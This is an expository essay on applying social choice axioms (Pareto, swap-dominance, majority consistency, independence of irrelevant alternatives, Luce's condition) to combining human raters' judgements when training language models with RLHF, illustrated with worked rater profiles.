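# Dominance and independence axioms for combining human judgements of AI outputs

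## How do many people's judgements of AI outputs become one ranking?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group combines its members' preferences or judgements into one collective decision. It grew out of arguments about voting in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of counting ballots. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form by asking which conditions any method of counting could meet. Researchers have recently applied the theory to artificial intelligence. Developers of language models ask people which of two responses is better and train the model on the answers. People often disagree, but training has to produce one model, so some step must settle the disagreement, and that step is in effect a voting rule even if nobody designed it as one.

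### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that already produces fluent text. The developer samples two outputs, or responses, from the model for the same prompt and asks a person, called a rater, to pick the one they prefer. Raters sometimes rank more than two outputs. When OpenAI gathered public views in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, each participant ranked four possible outputs for a prompt. Developers often break such rankings into pairs (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026), so a ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons.

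However many comparisons a developer pays for, they cover a tiny part of what the model could write. So the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a number r, higher for outputs that raters tend to prefer, and relies on it to generalise to outputs that nobody has compared. To connect the numbers with the raters' choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, on which a rater prefers a to b with probability

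P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting means choosing r so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the logistic loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison that the reward model gets right by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it gets wrong by the same margin adds 2.13. Nothing in the formula records who made the comparison.

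The last step trains the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) to produce outputs with high reward. The developer maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

the average reward of the policy π's outputs y to prompts x, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_base. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(β · r) and rescales, so when β is large a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. They still have to reconcile the comparisons that conflict.

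### Where human judgement enters current training

Reward now comes from other sources as well as human comparisons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using rule-based checkers to provide the reward for code, logic and instruction-following, and a verifier model for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers trained a reward model on curated pairwise preferences, with a loss of the kind given above. This model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the resulting Bradley–Terry win rate is the reward. A language model grades research reports against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fixed rules and learned reward models.

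Rankings can also be based on written principles. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave, and its post on the 2026 version explains that Claude uses the document to make training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic also still uses crowd workers, whose tasks include "preference selection" according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek has moved further from the classical recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers gave up conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, they trained the language model to judge outputs against rubrics, using only a small and diverse set of human annotations.

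When a unit test or a known solution decides whether an output is correct, there is little disagreement left to aggregate. In other cases, the problem mostly shifts to combining criteria or principles. A rubric splits quality into separate criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a judge model assesses these one by one, and the scores are then combined into a single number. Criteria can conflict, just as people's judgements can. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that writing a constitution already means aggregating principles, and that someone must use discretion where the principles conflict.

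### Five raters and three outputs

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and the model offers three outputs: A is frank, B is mild and C is vague. Five raters rank them. Three raters want frankness and rank A ≻ B ≻ C, where ≻ means "is better than". Two find A hurtful and rank B ≻ C ≻ A. Such a list of all the raters' rankings is a *profile*. It fixes how many raters take each side on each pair:

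| Raters who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | – |

A beats B by 3–2 and beats C by 3–2, while B beats C by 5–0.

One can take the 3–2 split between A and B as noise. On this view the raters are five imperfect instruments pointed at the same fact. One of the two outputs really is better, each rater perceives the difference with some error, and the split is evidence of how large the difference is. RLHF methods assume something of this kind, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*: there is a true reward function, and human preferences reflect it up to noise. If so, pooling the answers is a sound way to find it. The classic support is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social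 Choice Theory* sets out. If each judge is right with the same probability above one half, and the judges err independently, the majority is more reliable than any single judge and approaches certainty as the group grows. Five raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time give a correct majority about 68 per cent of the time. (If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them, at about 32 per cent.)

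The split may instead reflect a lasting difference in preference. Three raters like frankness, two do not, and all five would answer the same way tomorrow. A thousand more raters from the same population would still divide about three to two. In that case, there is no hidden fact about A and B for the extra raters to uncover, and any single ranking has to match one group's preference and contradict the other's.

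The logistic loss is the same on both readings, but the pairwise counts in this example are hard to reconcile with one true Bradley–Terry reward. If such a reward existed, the majority for A over B would imply r(A) > r(B), and A would then have to beat C by more than B does. Instead, B beats C 5–0 and A beats C only 3–2. With five raters that could be a sampling accident, but if the counts represent shares of a large population, no reward function reproduces them. The fitting procedure still returns one. Setting r(C) to 0 and minimising the loss over the fifteen comparisons gives r(A) ≈ 1.24 and r(B) ≈ 1.55. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A and implies that 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do.

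This is hard to call an estimate, since there was no such quantity to estimate. The fit ranks B first because B's unanimous win over C outweighs A's narrow lead over B, and combining preferences in this way is what a voting rule does. Policy training then increases B's lead. If the starting model gives the three outputs equally often and β is 1, the trained policy gives B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With the same five people's judgements and β = 10, it gives B about 95 per cent of the time.

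If the Bradley–Terry assumption held, the main rules would all return the same ranking. An output with a higher reward would beat every lower-reward output by majority and would also have a higher average share of wins.

### Two rules and two winners

An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes any profile and returns a collective result, such as a ranking, a winner, a reward function or a probability distribution over outputs. Two rules come up often in work on RLHF.

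The **Borda rule** ranks outputs by their average share of pairwise comparisons won. Equivalently, each rater gives an output one point for every output they place below it. With three outputs, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. In the example, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2. The shares of comparisons won are 60, 70 and 20 per cent, so the ranking is B, A, C. The Bradley–Terry fit gave the same order, and a later section proves that the two orders always match when the rewards are unrestricted.

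The **Copeland rule** ranks each output by how many others it beats by majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so the ranking is A, B, C.

There is an argument for each winner. Most raters prefer A to every other output, but two in five rank it last, and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and they report the long-standing complaint that it rewards bland answers at the expense of distinctive ones.

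A developer can switch from one rule to the other without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues write that in many prominent deployments, developers replace the raters' separate answers on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model, on the assumption that the minority is noise. The training data for the example would then contain only A over B, A over C, and B over C. A reward model that fits these verdicts puts A first, which is the Copeland result, so replacing the raters' answers changes the winner.

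In larger examples, every option can win under some well-known rule. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters in which 4 rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 4 rank A ≻ C ≻ B, 9 rank B ≻ C ≻ A, 4 rank C ≻ A ≻ B and 2 rank C ≻ B ≻ A. Borda puts C first with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then defeats B by 12 to 11. Under ranked pairs, B comes first. The majority preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and ranked pairs discards the one with the narrowest margin, A over B.

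### Why judge a rule by axioms

Five raters who rank three outputs can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles, even without ties. A rule may assign any of six rankings to each profile, so the number of possible rules has 6,051 digits. Arrow searched these rules by writing down *axioms*, properties that a rule must have on every profile it may receive, and asking which rules satisfy all of them.

The method works very well when there are only two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: it accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never moves against a change in votes, so that one extra vote breaks a tie. Anyone who rejects majority rule between two options must therefore reject at least one of these conditions, and can say which. For example, requiring a two-thirds majority for any change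 violates the third condition because it favours the existing option, though there may be good reasons to do so.

Engineers might prefer to judge a rule by how well it performs on real data. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) object that axiomatic guarantees are typically worst-case and ignore which profiles occur in practice, so requiring them can rule out mechanisms that would do well on realistic data. The objection has some merit, because violating an axiom does little harm if it happens only on profiles that never occur.

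But a performance test needs a standard of success, and when raters genuinely disagree, any standard already favours one side. The usual test of a reward model is the proportion of comparisons it predicts correctly. On the five raters' fifteen comparisons, the ranking A, B, C scores 11 and the ranking B, A, C scores 10, so accuracy favours A, while the logistic loss on the same data favours B. To choose between the two measures, a developer has to decide how a collective ranking should reflect the raters' preferences. All five raters prefer B to C, and both rules rank B above C. Three of the five prefer A to each of the alternatives, but only Copeland ranks A first.

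## When does one AI output dominate another?

All five raters in the example prefer B to C, but only three prefer A to B. Either fact could be a reason to rank one output above another, but the unanimous preference is clearly the better reason. Researchers use the word *dominance* for several relations of this kind. Each definition gives a condition on how the raters rank two outputs, and the corresponding axiom says that the aggregation rule should rank the outputs accordingly whenever that condition holds. A stronger condition holds on fewer profiles, so its axiom is usually easier to accept but settles fewer comparisons.

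Mathematics cannot show that anyone ought to accept an axiom. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) point out in *What's in an axiom?* that justifying one takes philosophical or ethical argument, or an appeal to common sense. So each axiom below needs an argument as well as a definition.

### Unanimous dominance

Output a *unanimously dominates* output b if every rater ranks a above b. **Pareto optimality** (PO) requires the collective ranking to put a above b whenever a unanimously dominates b. For a rule that returns winners instead of a ranking, PO means that a unanimously dominated output cannot win. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that every standard voting method satisfies PO, but trained reward models can violate it, as a later section explains.

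In the example, PO excludes the three rankings that put C above B. It leaves A > B > C (the Copeland result), B > A > C (the Borda result) and B > C > A, so it doesn't help choose between A and B. A weaker axiom, which Endriss and Schmidtlein call Unanimity, requires an output to win only when every rater ranks it first. The five raters don't all rank the same output first, so Unanimity would allow even C to win.

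The premise of PO is harder to meet as the group grows. Suppose all raters prefer a to b, but each picks b by accident 1 per cent of the time. Five raters are unanimous 95 per cent of the time, but a thousand raters are unanimous in about one of every 23,000 comparisons. A developer with many raters therefore needs a premise that allows some dissent.

### Swap-dominance

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, define such a premise. Take any ranking that puts a above b, and exchange the two outputs while leaving everything else in place. Output a *swap-dominates* b if, for every such ranking, at least as many raters hold it as hold the swapped version. With three outputs, there are three rankings to check for each pair. For A and B in the example they are:

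| A above B | Raters | After the swap | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 3 | B ≻ A ≻ C | 0 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | 0 | B ≻ C ≻ A | 2 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0 | C ≻ B ≻ A | 0 |

The second row fails because two raters hold B ≻ C ≻ A and none hold its swap, A ≻ C ≻ B. So A does not swap-dominate B, even though most raters rank A above B. B does not swap-dominate A either, because of the first row. B does swap-dominate C, because no rater puts C above B and so every swapped ranking has a count of zero.

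The same reasoning shows that unanimous dominance implies swap-dominance. Swap-dominance implies at least a weak majority, because the left-hand counts add up to the number of raters who prefer a to b, the right-hand counts add up to the number who prefer b to a, and no row has a larger count on the right than on the left.

*Swap-dominance efficiency* requires that if a swap-dominates b and the rule selects b as a winner, it must also select a. This is a weak requirement, since a rule that declared every output a joint winner on every profile would satisfy it while violating PO. Noothigattu and colleagues also define a strong version, under which b cannot win if a swap-dominates b and b does not swap-dominate a. Borda and Copeland satisfy the strong version, which implies PO for winners. Plurality, which selects the output with the most first places, satisfies only the weak version.

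The weak axiom can be defended as a fairness requirement because it follows from three others. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies it if the rule counts all raters equally, treats all outputs alike and never penalises an output for moving up in someone's ranking. Suppose that a swap-dominates b, but b wins and a loses. For each ranking with a above b, count how many more raters hold it than hold the version with a and b swapped, and swap a and b for that many of the raters who hold it. This moves b up and a down, so b should still win and a should still lose. But the new profile is the old one with the names of a and b swapped, so a rule that treats outputs alike must now select a, which is a contradiction.

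One might object that a developer often should not treat outputs alike. If one output gives dangerous instructions and the other doesn't, the fact that slightly more raters prefer the dangerous one seems a poor reason to choose it. The natural reply is that the developer can exclude unacceptable outputs before any vote. Noothigattu and colleagues do something similar in their system, which uses a vote only if legal constraints do not settle the decision.

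### Majority dominance

The weakest premise is that more than half of the raters rank a above b. These majorities can form a cycle, in which case no rule can follow all of them, so the usual axioms apply only where no cycle prevents the rule from following the majority.

**Pairwise majority consistency** (PMC) requires that if the majority's verdicts on all pairs together form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Ge and colleagues qualify this for linear reward models, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features. A linear model may be unable to produce the majority's ranking, even when a linear reward can represent each individual rater's ranking, so for these models PMC applies only if some linear reward produces the majority's ranking.

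**Condorcet consistency** constrains only the choice of winner. It requires the rule to select the *Condorcet winner*, an output that beats every other output by majority, whenever one exists. **Majority consistency** is weaker because it applies only when more than half of the raters rank the same output first, and it requires that output to win. Such an output is always a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner may be ranked first by few raters. For example, if two raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, two rank C ≻ B ≻ A and one ranks B ≻ A ≻ C, then B beats both A and C by 3–2, although only one rater ranks it first.

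PMC can impose no constraint in cases where the other two apply. Suppose three raters all put an output D first, and then rank the rest A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. The majority preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, so PMC doesn't require any particular ranking, although D is the obvious winner. Conversely, Condorcet consistency doesn't constrain the order below the winner.

All three axioms apply to the original five raters' rankings. Three of the five rank A first, so A is the Condorcet winner, and the majority's ranking is A, B, C. Copeland returns this ranking, but Borda puts B first and so violates all three axioms.

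### Swap-dominance in the Moral Machine

Noothigattu and colleagues developed swap-dominance because they wanted a system that could choose in a split second among any set of options, including ones that nobody had judged. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, where visitors judged dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and it must harm one group or another. The dataset contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

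The researchers described each option by 23 features, such as the number of people harmed and whether they were crossing legally. For each person i, they fitted a vector of weights βᵢ, so that option x has average utility βᵢ · x. The person's actual utilities vary normally around these averages. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. A car could not evaluate 1.3 million models in an emergency, so they averaged the weight vectors into one summary model, β̄. In a dilemma, the system selects the option with the highest β̄ · x.

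Swap-dominance justifies that last step. Write μ for an option's average utility in the summary model, and take two possible utility values with u₁ > u₂. The chance (strictly, the probability density) that a gets u₁ and b gets u₂ is exp(2(u₁ − u₂)(μₐ − μ_b)) times the chance that they get them the other way round. If μₐ ≥ μ_b, this factor is at least 1, so a swap-dominates b. Swap-dominance therefore puts all the options in one order. By the main theorem, any rule that satisfies swap-dominance efficiency will then include the top option among its winners. Borda, Copeland and plurality are all such rules, and the researchers conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

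They also prove a property they call *stability*. If some options are removed and at least one winner remains, a stable rule selects exactly the remaining winners. Borda is not stable in general. If one rater ranks x ≻ u ≻ v ≻ y ≻ w and another ranks y ≻ w ≻ x ≻ u ≻ v, Borda selects x with 6 points to y's 5, but without u and v it selects y by 3 points to 2. Under the summary model, both Borda and Copeland are stable because each selects the option with the highest average utility.

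To test the averaging step, the researchers compared the system's choice with the Borda winner over rankings sampled from the individual models. The choices matched in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure only the loss from averaging, which is small. Nobody knows whether the system chooses as the 1.3 million people would. The individual models are probably rough, because the method had to estimate 23 weights from about 14 answers per person. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 answers per person, the fitted models led to the correct winner only 74.6 per cent of the time.

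The theorem is also about the summary model's rankings, not the original raters'. Suppose we assign each of the five raters a utility of 2 for their favourite output, 1 for their middle output and 0 for their last. The averages are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B wins. B swap-dominates A in the summary model, although it did not among the raters. If the three who want frankness were more consistent in choosing A, their fitted utility for it might be 3 instead of 2. A's average would then rise to 1.8 and A would win, even though no rater's ranking had changed. So averaging decides between A and B before any voting rule applies. It does at least preserve unanimity, since if a has a higher utility than b in every individual model, it also has a higher average.

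### Dominance by position

In 2022 three researchers extended this theory to weaker kinds of dominance. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, consider majority dominance, with ties allowed, and *position-dominance*. Output a position-dominates b if, for every j, at least as many raters place a in their top j as place b there. In the example:

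| | Raters who rank it first | Raters who rank it in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 |

A and B both position-dominate C, but neither dominates the other. Position-dominance fits rules that award points by position. With three outputs, the Borda score is the sum of the two columns, which gives 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. Any other scoring rule weights the columns differently, but an output that is at least as high as another in both columns never scores less. When neither output dominates the other, the weights determine which scores higher. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place w and a last place nothing, A gets 3 points and B gets 2 + 3w, so B wins when w is more than a third.

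Swap-dominance implies both position-dominance and weak majority dominance. (Fioravanti and colleagues restate swap-dominance with a strict inequality. Under that version, even B would not swap-dominate C, because no rater holds B ≻ A ≻ C or its swap.) The two weaker relations can conflict with each other. Fioravanti and colleagues give a profile of eleven raters from Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah's *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* Four raters rank x ≻ y ≻ z, two rank y ≻ x ≻ z, three rank y ≻ z ≻ x and two rank z ≻ x ≻ y. The raters prefer x to y by 6 to 5, but y has more first places (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8).

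Each relation yields an efficiency axiom, which requires a rule that selects b to also select any output that dominates b. All scoring rules satisfy the position-based axiom. The majority-based axiom is much harder to satisfy. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a rule that selects any one of them must select all three. Fioravanti and colleagues show that seven well-known rules violate this axiom, though the Schwartz rule, which would select all three outputs in the cycle, does not. No rule can satisfy a strong version, which excludes beaten outputs, on such a profile because it would leave no winner.

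Fioravanti and colleagues then show that these difficulties disappear if each output's utility varies independently around its own average, according to one of several common distributions. Majority and position then give the same order, and many rules select the same stable winner. They take this agreement between notions of dominance to justify the winner, which seems too strong, since the assumed distribution forces the agreement. A population divided like the five raters does not fit such a model, and the notions of dominance then give different orders.

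### Is it fair to follow a unanimous preference?

The argument for PO is that ranking C above B would go against all five raters. PO applies only when the raters agree, so using it never means siding with some raters against others.

The main objection is that people can agree for incompatible reasons. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) argues that a shared preference should not bind society when people hold it for different reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

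People can all prefer one AI output to another even when following it is certain to make them worse off in total. Suppose two neighbours ask a model for advice on a boundary dispute, and one output recommends going to court while the other recommends settling. Each neighbour is 80 per cent sure of winning in court. Compared with settling, winning is better by 1 and losing is worse by 2, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from going to court. Both therefore prefer the first output. But one of them must lose, so their combined change is certain to be 1 − 2 = −1. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, for example if they all prefer a confident answer that is false.

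However, rankings alone don't show whether a consensus is mistaken, so a rule that uses only rankings and sometimes reverses unanimous preferences will do so regardless of whether the raters were mistaken. Correcting mistakes requires other information, such as the raters' reasons or a check of the facts, which a developer can gather before aggregating. The objection is therefore a good reason to inform raters better and to discount preferences that rest on error, but a much weaker reason to accept a rule that violates PO on the preferences that remain.

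### Is it fair to follow the majority?

If each rater counts equally, siding with the majority on a pair of outputs overrules the fewest people. When the majority's verdicts form a ranking, that ranking contradicts fewer individual comparisons than any other. Accuracy is another reason to follow the majority if the raters are imperfect judges of one true ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, under a standard model of such errors, the number of votes PMC rules need to recover that ranking grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives.

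This advantage depends on where the errors come from. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, studies systems that predict people's votes instead of collecting them. It proves that Borda is robust to prediction errors and PMC rules are not, where a robust rule gives the same result on the predictions as on the true preferences. So a developer who fills in missing judgements with a model has some reason to prefer Borda, even though that means giving up PMC.

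The more serious objection is about fairness over many decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that if a fixed 51 per cent of voters always agree, majority voting gives them 100 per cent of the decisions. If our five raters judge a hundred prompts and divide the same way each time, the two who dislike frankness lose to the other three every time.

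Averaging people's models, as the Moral Machine system does, reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and show that the minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputed cases. In their set-up, the minority's share falls as the groups disagree on more pairs. A 40 per cent minority wins about 37 per cent of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all pairs, about 26 per cent if they disagree on five-sixths, and only about 12 per cent if they disagree on 94 per cent.

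A defender of majority rule can reply that majorities usually shift. If five raters each prefer either output with equal probability, independently on each question, each of them will be in the majority about 69 per cent of the time. This reply works well when people disagree about different things on different prompts, but it doesn't help a minority that loses every time. Chandak and colleagues instead propose proportional rules, which a later section examines. If such a rule gave the two raters their favourite on four prompts out of ten, it would violate majority consistency on those four, but it need not violate PO on any of them, because nobody ranks C above B.

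## What do the independence axioms forbid?

All five raters rank C below B, so C cannot win under any rule that satisfies PO. Yet under the Borda rule, whether A or B wins depends on C. Independence axioms forbid this kind of dependence. Researchers use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for three different conditions, and a rule can easily satisfy one while violating another.

### Changing the rankings and changing the menu

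Arrow's **independence of irrelevant alternatives** (IIA) requires that if every rater orders a and b the same way in two profiles over the same outputs, the collective order of a and b must also be the same in both. Suppose the three raters who want frankness decide that a vague answer is better than a mild one, and now rank A ≻ C ≻ B. No rater has changed their mind about A and B, but B's Borda score falls from 7 to 4 while A's stays at 6. A therefore overtakes B, which violates IIA.

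**Menu independence** requires that removing an output from the set on offer (the "menu"), with the profile otherwise the same, leave the order of the others unchanged. If the developer deletes C, A leads B by 3 points to 2, so Borda violates this condition too.

| Borda scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Three raters move C above B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Developer deletes C | 3 | 2 | – |

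Both reversals happen because, under Borda, a rater who ranks a above b adds one point to a's lead over b, plus another for every output ranked between them. In the original profile, the three raters contribute 3 × 1 = 3 points to A, and the two raters, who place C between B and A, contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to B. Moving C up doubles the three raters' contribution to 6, and deleting C halves the two raters' contribution to 2, so either change puts A ahead.

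The same thing happens to a fitted reward model. The Bradley–Terry fit to all fifteen comparisons put B ahead of A by 0.31. A fit to only the five comparisons between A and B puts A ahead by ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41. With β = 10, the trained policy gives A 98 per cent of the time, instead of B 95 per cent of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. The RLHF policy gave one output almost all its probability when there were three outputs to choose from, and almost none when the third was missing.

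A rule can satisfy menu independence or IIA without satisfying the other. Suppose the developer computes Borda scores once, over A, B and C, and keeps them after withdrawing C. B stays above A, so menu independence holds, but the scores depend on where the raters placed C, so IIA fails. Similarly, a trained reward model's score for an output doesn't change when other outputs become unavailable, but it depends on which outputs were in the training data. Conversely, a rule could follow the majority when there are two outputs and copy the same rater's ranking every time there are more. This rule satisfies IIA on every menu, but adding C can reverse its order of A and B, so menu independence fails.

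Arrow defended IIA with the case of a candidate who dies after the poll, but this example supports menu independence instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the voters' preferences presumably stay the same and only the set of available candidates changes.

### Should other outputs count?

The practical argument for IIA is that a developer who wants to order two outputs only has to ask raters about those two. Without IIA, the order may depend on where raters would place any other output the model could have produced. Arrow similarly argued that nobody can observe preferences over options that are not available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives no reason to ignore options that are available. In the US presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of George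 W. Bush and Al Gore, yet IIA excludes opinions of Nader from the comparison of Bush with Gore. Likewise, if a developer has already paid for comparisons with C, IIA excludes them when ordering the other two outputs.

A better argument, at least for AI outputs, is that whoever chooses the comparison outputs can influence the winner without altering any judgement. Raters judge only the outputs that someone sampled, and another sample could give another winner. With A and B alone, A wins under Borda. Adding C makes B win. Adding a still harsher output D, which the three raters place just below A and the two place last, makes A win again by 11 points to 9. Raters can also influence the winner. With only A, B and C, the three could make A win by falsely reporting A ≻ C ≻ B, a problem that a later section discusses.

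The main argument against IIA is that comparisons with other outputs carry information about how strongly people feel. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, observe that a rule that satisfies IIA must ignore how strong preferences are. The two raters in the example prefer even a vague answer to a frank one, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike frankness. Unlike majority rule, Borda uses this evidence.

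Peitler and Schlag (2024) borrow a more dramatic example in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Someone must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x. The chooser then learns that those four get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth dies under x and lives under y. Almost everyone would now choose y. The children still rank x and y the same way, so the choice changes because of information about how much is at stake for each child. Their preferences over other options, such as one in which a healthy child dies, would show how much is at stake, but IIA forbids using those preferences if the other options aren't available.

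Peitler and Schlag start from rules that respect unanimous preferences, treat everyone alike and rank even lotteries over the alternatives rationally. No such rule satisfies both IIA and menu independence, so they weaken one condition at a time, and only for alternatives that are not "comparable" to the rest. An alternative is comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. Given enough alternatives, weakening either condition leaves exactly one rule. Both rules rescale each person's utility to run from 0 for their worst alternative to 1 for their best, then add up the utilities. The rule that keeps IIA takes the best and worst from the menu, while the rule that keeps menu independence takes them from everything that could conceivably be on offer.

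The two rules give different results in the kindergarten case. If only x and y are available, the rule that keeps IIA gives x four points and y one, so x wins and the fifth child dies. Under the other rule, if each healthy child's scale includes their own death, an extra toy is worth almost nothing and y wins. The case is therefore a reason to relax IIA in particular.

Menu independence also has a well-known counterexample, which Peitler and Schlag take from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take one when there are two. Such a case is harder to find among AI outputs, because a user normally sees one response and never learns which others the developer sampled. Menu independence therefore seems reasonable here, whereas IIA requires discarding relevant evidence.

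But Borda is a crude way to use that evidence. Nitzan and Nitzan concede that it assigns utilities in an arbitrary form and assumes everyone shares them. The three raters may care enormously about frankness, but they can't show it unless the sample includes an output they would place between A and B. A developer could ask raters directly how strong their preferences are, or score every output against a reference sample fixed in advance. The choice of sample would still matter, but nobody could adjust it after seeing the results.

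### Luce's condition

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the phrase its third meaning in 1959. **Luce's condition** applies to choice probabilities and requires the odds of choosing a over b to be the same in every set of options that contains both.

The five raters satisfy it for A and B. When asked for their favourite, they split 3–2 between A and B whether or not C is an option, even though adding C changes the Borda winner. They violate it for A and C, because the odds of choosing A over C are 3 to 2 when those are the only options but 3 to 0 when B is also available. The two raters who prefer C to A then choose B.

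Luce's condition leads directly to the model behind RLHF. Pick any output z as a yardstick, and let exp(r(x)) be the odds of choosing x over z. If the odds never depend on the set S on offer, the probability of choosing x from S must be

P(x | S) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y in S. Economists call this the logit model, and with two outputs it is the Bradley–Terry model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a recent overview, describes it as heavily used for reward learning.

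The logit model makes implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a model guesses a user's favourite pet, and half the users love dogs and half love cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. If the developer adds "feline", the cat lovers divide between the two synonyms, so "dog" gets 1/2 and "cat" and "feline" get 1/4 each. The odds of "dog" over "cat" rise from 1 to 2. To keep them at 1, the logit model would have to give each word a third, as if some dog lovers had switched to cats because a synonym was added. Gérard Debreu made the same point in 1960, and the textbook version uses red and blue buses.

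Individuals violate the condition in other ways. *DeepHalo* (2026) lists three familiar patterns: an option loses appeal when a similar one appears, gains appeal next to one that is clearly worse, and gains appeal as a compromise between extremes. AI models that choose among options can violate it too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of one, Jev, on banking queries. Adding an option changed the model's top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, or 15 per cent if the new option was a clone of an existing one. In contested cases, the rates were 14 to 16 per cent, and 31 per cent for clones.

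### When raters choose from more than two outputs

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the mismatch can make RLHF favour the outputs that most people like less. Its model has two types of rater and two categories of output. Each rater likes one category and is indifferent among its outputs, so they pick at random from those on offer.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the category that contains x₁ and x₂, and 40 per cent prefer the one that contains y. If a query shows x₁ and y, x₁ wins 60 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward correctly puts it ahead by ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41. If the query shows all three outputs, the majority splits evenly between x₁ and x₂, which get 30 per cent each, while y gets 40 per cent. The logit model must then put y ahead by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 to match these shares, so policy training favours the output that the minority prefers.

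Xu and colleagues prove a general version for queries with k responses sampled from the starting model. Let ζ be the share of that model's outputs that fall in the majority's category. As the data grow, RLHF stops producing the majority's category altogether if the share of raters who prefer it is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

F is the average share of responses that belong to the majority's category, taken over queries that contain both categories. With two responses per query (k = 2), F is always one half, so any majority is enough. In the simulations, ζ is 0.8 and the majority is 60 per cent. The threshold rises to 66 per cent with four responses per query and 78 per cent with ten, so a 60 per cent majority loses in both cases. The threshold also rises with ζ, so the failure is more likely when the starting model is better at giving most people what they want. Direct preference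 optimization fails under the same condition.

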